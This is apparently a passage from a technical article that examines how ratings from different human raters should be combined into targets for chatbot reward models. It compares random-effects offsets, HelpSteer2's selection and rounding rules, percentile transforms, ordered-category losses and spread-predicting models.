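In Raj's estimates, the offsets of people rating chatbot answers on a slider have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 23.5, a ratio of 0.46. Some of the remaining error comes from the reward model. If the raters' own noise is 20 points, the ratio is 0.54. With these two ratios, a simple mean of ratings from different people would have an error 10% to 14% larger than a mean with known offsets. The running example's 12% falls within this range.

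These offsets probably overstate severity. The reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, with a penalty that kept its scores centred near zero. Training therefore did little to make it score good answers to easy questions higher than mediocre answers to hard ones, so someone who asked easy questions could look lenient.

A stricter test supports this suspicion. When Raj hid whole conversations instead of single ratings, the gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. Part of what looks like a rater's habit seems to come from the conversation. P-GenRM, a method that groups raters into learned types, did better on this test, with a gain of 8.13%.

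Pair accuracy stayed at 0.6834 because upward-sloping lines keep the scores in order. The Bradley-Terry loss improved by 5.7%, but a minority of raters account for the gain, and the loss on the median pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one subtracts two scores from the same rater, so the slopes must be responsible.

PEBS predicts the rating each person will give, which is a different task from finding the best single target for an answer. On PluriHarms, for example, PEBS reduced prediction error by 9.66%. But if all 100 people rated all 150 prompts, a random-effects model with rater offsets ranks the prompts exactly as the simple mean does.

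### Other datasets and base models

The gain is not universal. On OASST2, a collection of assistant conversations, Raj grouped the data by author and found a gain of only 1.21%. The interval for this figure excludes zero, but the gain was not significant in a second test.

Raj's formula uses the estimated spread of the raters' lines, their noise and the number of ratings each gave to forecast the gain. On four datasets with continuous ratings, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the measured gains. On MultiPref, where people compare two answers on a five-point scale, the forecast was 17.96% but the measured gain was 0.47%. Raj thinks the forecast was wrong because ratings on this scale do not follow the bell curves that the formula assumes. A developer should therefore check on held-out ratings whether a rater model helps, even when the estimated differences between raters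 are large.

The most striking results come from HelpSteer2, where Raj had no rater identifiers and so treated the five rated attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. The table shows how much using a separate line for each attribute reduced the error in predicting coherence, for each underlying language model and each attribute used to train the reward model.

| Language model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
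|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |

A change of −171% means the error became 2.7 times as large. In the two cases that went wrong, the reward model's coherence scores had collapsed into a narrow band, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.32, compared with 0.65 for the human scores. A slope is difficult to estimate from scores that barely vary. Raj treats the collapse as a symptom that accompanies the failures and does not claim that it causes them.

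The successes and failures in this table are weak evidence about severity, because average scores differ much more between attributes than between human raters. Coherence averages 3.64 in HelpSteer2 and complexity only 1.70, so a single line for all attributes will fit poorly, and separate lines will help if the reward model works at all.

### Training on corrected scores

Raj ran two further experiments that go beyond adjusting a finished model. In one, Raj used the corrected reward model to relabel the PRISM pairs, then trained new language models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in one run.

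These gains are large, but the correction for raters is very unlikely to have caused them. If both answers in a pair are corrected with the same rater's line, and that line slopes upwards, the corrected and uncorrected scores give the same winner, so the labels are identical. More likely, the gains arose because the reward model's labels are more consistent than the human choices they replaced. Relabelling the pairs with uncorrected scores would test this.

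The other experiment used reinforcement learning with a different reward model. Performance collapsed with uncorrected rewards once the language model reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting point, but held up with corrected rewards, according to a separate judge's scores.

The theory of penalised training suggests a simple reason. With penalty strength $\lambda$, replacing the reward $r$ with $\alpha r+\beta$ changes the earlier factor $\exp(r/\lambda)$ to $\exp(\alpha r/\lambda)$. The offset $\beta$ cancels because it is the same for every answer. A slope of $\alpha=0.5$ therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Crediting the correction for raters would first require checking whether a larger penalty protects the uncorrected version equally well.

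### Discarding ratings that disagree

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues dealt with differences between raters by selecting ratings, not by modelling the raters. They first collected three ratings per answer. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points on the 0-to-4 scale, two more people rated the answer. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most, took their mean and rounded it to a whole number.

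This rule can change the target substantially. Suppose the first three ratings are 1, 2 and 4, and the two additional ratings are 3 and 4. The simple mean of all five is 2.8, but the three closest ratings are 3, 4 and 4, whose mean of 3.67 rounds to a target of 4. Discarding the 1 and 2 removes mistakes if those raters were wrong, but it loses the most useful information if they had noticed an error in the answer.

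Wang and colleagues also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points, and the vendor removed raters who persistently disagreed with others. About half of all the ratings went unused. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the initial data to 0.706 after they clarified the instructions and selected ratings, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of this rise comes from the selection itself, because keeping the three closest ratings increases agreement even among people who answer at random.

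*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) fitted models with random effects for raters and themes to the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits barely predicted how inconsistent each rater would be. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between raters. The paper concludes that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait, which slightly overstates the result, because a trait can be stable without being predictable from a questionnaire. The variation between themes matters more, because if a rater is reliable on some subjects and erratic on others, neither excluding that rater nor assigning them a single reliability weight works well.

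The mean of three whole-number ratings ends in 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so rounding it to a whole number moves it by a third of a point about two times in three. With noise of 0.8 points, equivalent to 20 on a 100-point scale, rounding raises the standard error of the mean from 0.46 to about 0.54. That is an increase of 16%, compared with 12% from unknown rater offsets in the running example. Much of the rounding error averages out over thousands of answers, as offsets do, but rounding is unnecessary because squared error works just as well with a target of 3.67 as with 4. Leaving the mean unrounded is a much easier improvement than fitting a random-effects model.

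### A small test of the combining rule

HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to testing how to combine judgements before training. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues again averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. They excluded pairs if these three judgements differed by more than 2 points or if the rounded average was 0.

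Before a final step that extrapolated its weights, the best reward model trained on these data scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Keeping the disputed pairs lowered this to 92.7. Also averaging all the judgements, instead of only the closest three, lowered it to 92.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset is better than a larger, noisier one.

The evidence against the full average is weak. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 92.5 has a standard error of about half a point, and the last drop was 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to pick the best of several saved versions of each model, so chance raises every score somewhat. The one-point drop without the filter is more credible, but it concerns which pairs to train on, not how to combine the judgements about them. A rater's severity affects neither result, because it cancels out when the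 rater compares two responses.

Their matched comparison of ratings and choices suggests that what raters are asked for matters more than how their answers are combined. Multiplying the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7, close to the 93.0 from training on ratings with squared error. Training the ratings model further on preferences raised its score to 93.7. When Wang and colleagues derived the preferences from differences between the ratings instead of asking raters for them, this second stage brought no improvement (92.9).

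The data format therefore mattered little as long as training used the strength of the preferences, but adding a second kind of judgement helped. This favours asking raters to compare answers they have scored equally if a developer has money for either more judgements or more modelling.

### Converting ratings to percentiles

For ReasonEdit, Chen and colleagues had five people each rate all 113,898 written critiques of AI-edited images on three five-point scales (logicality, accuracy and usefulness). They trained a reward model to predict the ratings. They excluded one rater, who gave mostly high scores with little variation.

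They then transformed the ratings of the remaining four. Let $P_j(x)$ be the share of rater $j$'s scores that are $x$ or lower. A score of $x$ becomes the midpoint

$$P'_j(x)=\frac{P_j(x-1)+P_j(x)}{2}.$$

The training target is $\Phi^{-1}(\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average of the four midpoints. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentile into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose a strict rater gives 10% of critiques a 5 and 30% a 4, while a lenient rater gives 60% a 5 and 25% a 4. As percentiles of each rater's own scores, the strict rater's 5 and 4 become 0.95 and 0.75, and the lenient rater's become 0.70 and 0.275. If one critique gets a 5 from the strict rater and a 4 from the lenient one, and another gets the reverse, both have a simple mean of 4.5. But their average percentiles are 0.61 and 0.73. The second critique ranks higher because a 4 is a low score for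 the lenient rater.

Because all four people rate everything, constant offsets between them would not affect a ranking by simple mean. The percentile method can still change the ranking because, like personal thresholds, it lets raters differ in the distance between scores. It also gives a finite target to an item with only top scores, without requiring the analyst to maximise a likelihood. For example, the lenient rater's 5 becomes 0.70, the midpoint of the top 60%. If that rater's opinions follow a bell curve, 0.70 marks the median of the opinions that would earn a 5.

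This method comes closest, among those tried on reward-model data, to correcting for both differences between raters and the ends of the scale. Chen and colleagues compared it with plain averages and report that it was slightly better than raw scores and z-scores (each rater's scores rescaled to the same mean and spread) in leave-one-out correlations, but they give no figures. This kind of test checks how well the combined scores of some raters agree with another rater's scores, so it compares training targets rather than the reward models trained on them.

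The finished reward model had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human scores on test data. Those human scores had gone through the same transformation, so the correlations are not evidence that the transformation helped.

The method would be riskier with data in which each rater scored fewer items and different ones. These raters all scored the same 113,898 critiques, so their percentiles are precise and refer to the same material. For a PRISM participant with 46 ratings, a percentile near the middle has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It also ranks an answer only against the others that participant happened to receive, so if someone received mostly good answers, many of them would be marked down.

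The excluded rater would affect the transformed scores more than the simple mean. Someone who gives nearly everything a 5 adds almost the same amount to every average, which barely changes the ranking. Z-scores would stretch that person's scores to the usual spread and turn a few stray 4s into very low scores. Percentiles would do the same to a lesser degree. A developer who standardises each rater's scores therefore has to screen raters more carefully than one who uses simple averages.

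### Ordered categories in the loss

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered-category model to comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Let $s$ be the difference between the rewards of two answers. Learned thresholds $\zeta_k$ divide the possible values of $s$ into bands, one for each level of preference. For a preference of strength $k$ in favour of the first answer, the probability is

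$$\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s),$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm. Their second loss drops the probability model and adds a penalty for every threshold on whose wrong side $s$ falls.

They compare these losses with three common ways of using the strength of a preference. The margin method subtracts a fixed number from $s$ before applying the Bradley-Terry loss, and the scaled method multiplies the loss by a fixed weight. Soft labels replace a certain choice with a probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". All three need numbers that the developer picks by hand. What each loss does to the reward difference follows from its formula:

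| Loss | "Slightly better" | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, margin or scaled | Keeps widening the gap | Keeps widening the gap |
| Soft labels | Settles at a gap of 1.1 | Settles at a gap of 2.9 |
| Ordered-category likelihood | Settles between two learned thresholds | Keeps widening the gap |

In the last row, the strongest preference is treated as censored, because "significantly better" means at least that much better, while "slightly better" has limits on both sides. As with items that have only top ratings, the likelihood of the top category doesn't limit how large the gap can grow. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a related result for the whole problem. If some solution puts every training example in its correct band, rewards and thresholds can grow without limit unless the developer penalizes their size.

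They report matching or exceeding the hand-tuned methods on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. On held-out comparisons, the predicted strength was within one level of the true one about 85% of the time. For comparison, always guessing "equally good" in HelpSteer2-Preference would be within one level about 55% of the time.

This supports modelling the categories of a scale instead of treating them as arbitrary numbers. The evidence about ratings is indirect because the data are graded preferences and the comparisons are with other preference losses, not with squared error on a simple mean. All raters share one set of thresholds, so random-effects models remain untested here.

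Adding rater terms to a loss for comparisons would not correct severity either. With a term $b_j$ for rater $j$, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes $\sigma(r_A-r_B+b_j)$. Severity cancels in the difference between the rewards, so $b_j$ can only represent a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first or second. Raters may have such habits. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing the answers in random order prevents this habit from favouring either one and requires no extra parameters.

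### When raters want different things

A more basic objection to the search for a better target is that any single number hides real disagreement. Suppose half the raters like short answers and give a short answer 80 and a long one 60, while the other half do the opposite. Both answers average 70, as would two answers that everyone considers mediocre.

Random effects for rater severity do not help here because every rater's average is 70. The offsets are therefore all zero, and the model treats the disagreement as noise. A censored model would leave the ratings as they are, because none is at a limit. HelpSteer2's selection rule can do worse, because it can remove the ratings that disagree. With five ratings of 80, 80, 80, 60 and 60 (or their equivalents on its scale), it would keep only the three 80s, so the remaining ratings would show perfect agreement.

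One response is to predict each person's rating and average afterwards. If $f_j(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by rater $j$, the target is the average prediction over a panel of $J$ people:

$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}f_j(x,y).$$

If raters differ only in severity, each rater's predicted score is a common score plus an offset, so the panel average ranks answers in the same order as the common score. Predicting raters individually can change the ranking only if they also differ in taste. Suppose 70% of a panel prefer the short answer above and 30% prefer the long one, and the panel's average ratings are 74 for the short answer and 66 for the long one. About 22% of the time, a random trio includes at least two people from the minority, and its simple means favour the long answer. A model that has learned each person's taste can predict the whole panel's ratings and get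 averages of 74 and 66 every time.

Over many prompts, a reward model trained on simple means also learns these averages, provided that the raters of each answer are a random sample of the panel. Predicting individual ratings is therefore most useful when raters aren't assigned at random. For instance, if only enthusiasts rate poetry, the method can estimate what the other raters would have thought of a poem, but only as well as their ratings of other texts allow. The developer still has to choose the panel and decide whose tastes count and how much.

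Another response keeps a single model but has it predict the spread of opinion along with the average. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains reward models of this kind. If the rewards of two answers are independent draws from bell curves with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

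If the means differ by 10 points, the probability that the answer with the higher mean is preferred is 76% when both standard deviations are 10, and 57% when both are 40. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent the second case only as a small difference in reward, so it cannot distinguish a divisive answer from one that is only slightly better.

*Diverging Preferences* adds 0.1 to every predicted standard deviation and replaces $\Phi$ with a logistic curve because these changes made training more stable. The censored loss for slider ratings also contains $\Phi$, so training with it might require the same substitution.

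Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread, since doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds guidance from two "anchors" to a model of this kind. In its simulation, five artificial raters vote on each pair, and every method trains on the average of their votes. Over 20 runs, the version with anchors had the best overall results for preference accuracy and recovery of the true means and standard deviations. The simulated opinions follow the bell curves that the model assumes, which favours it. Still, the improvement came from the reward model and didn't require a more complex way of combining votes than a simple average.

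Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so a developer whose reward model predicts a spread of ratings must still decide how to use that spread. The developer can reward the mean and ignore the spread, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, which steers the language model towards answers that nobody minds. The penalty may be sensible for a medical question, but in a satirical poem it would tend to remove whatever some people loved and others didn't.
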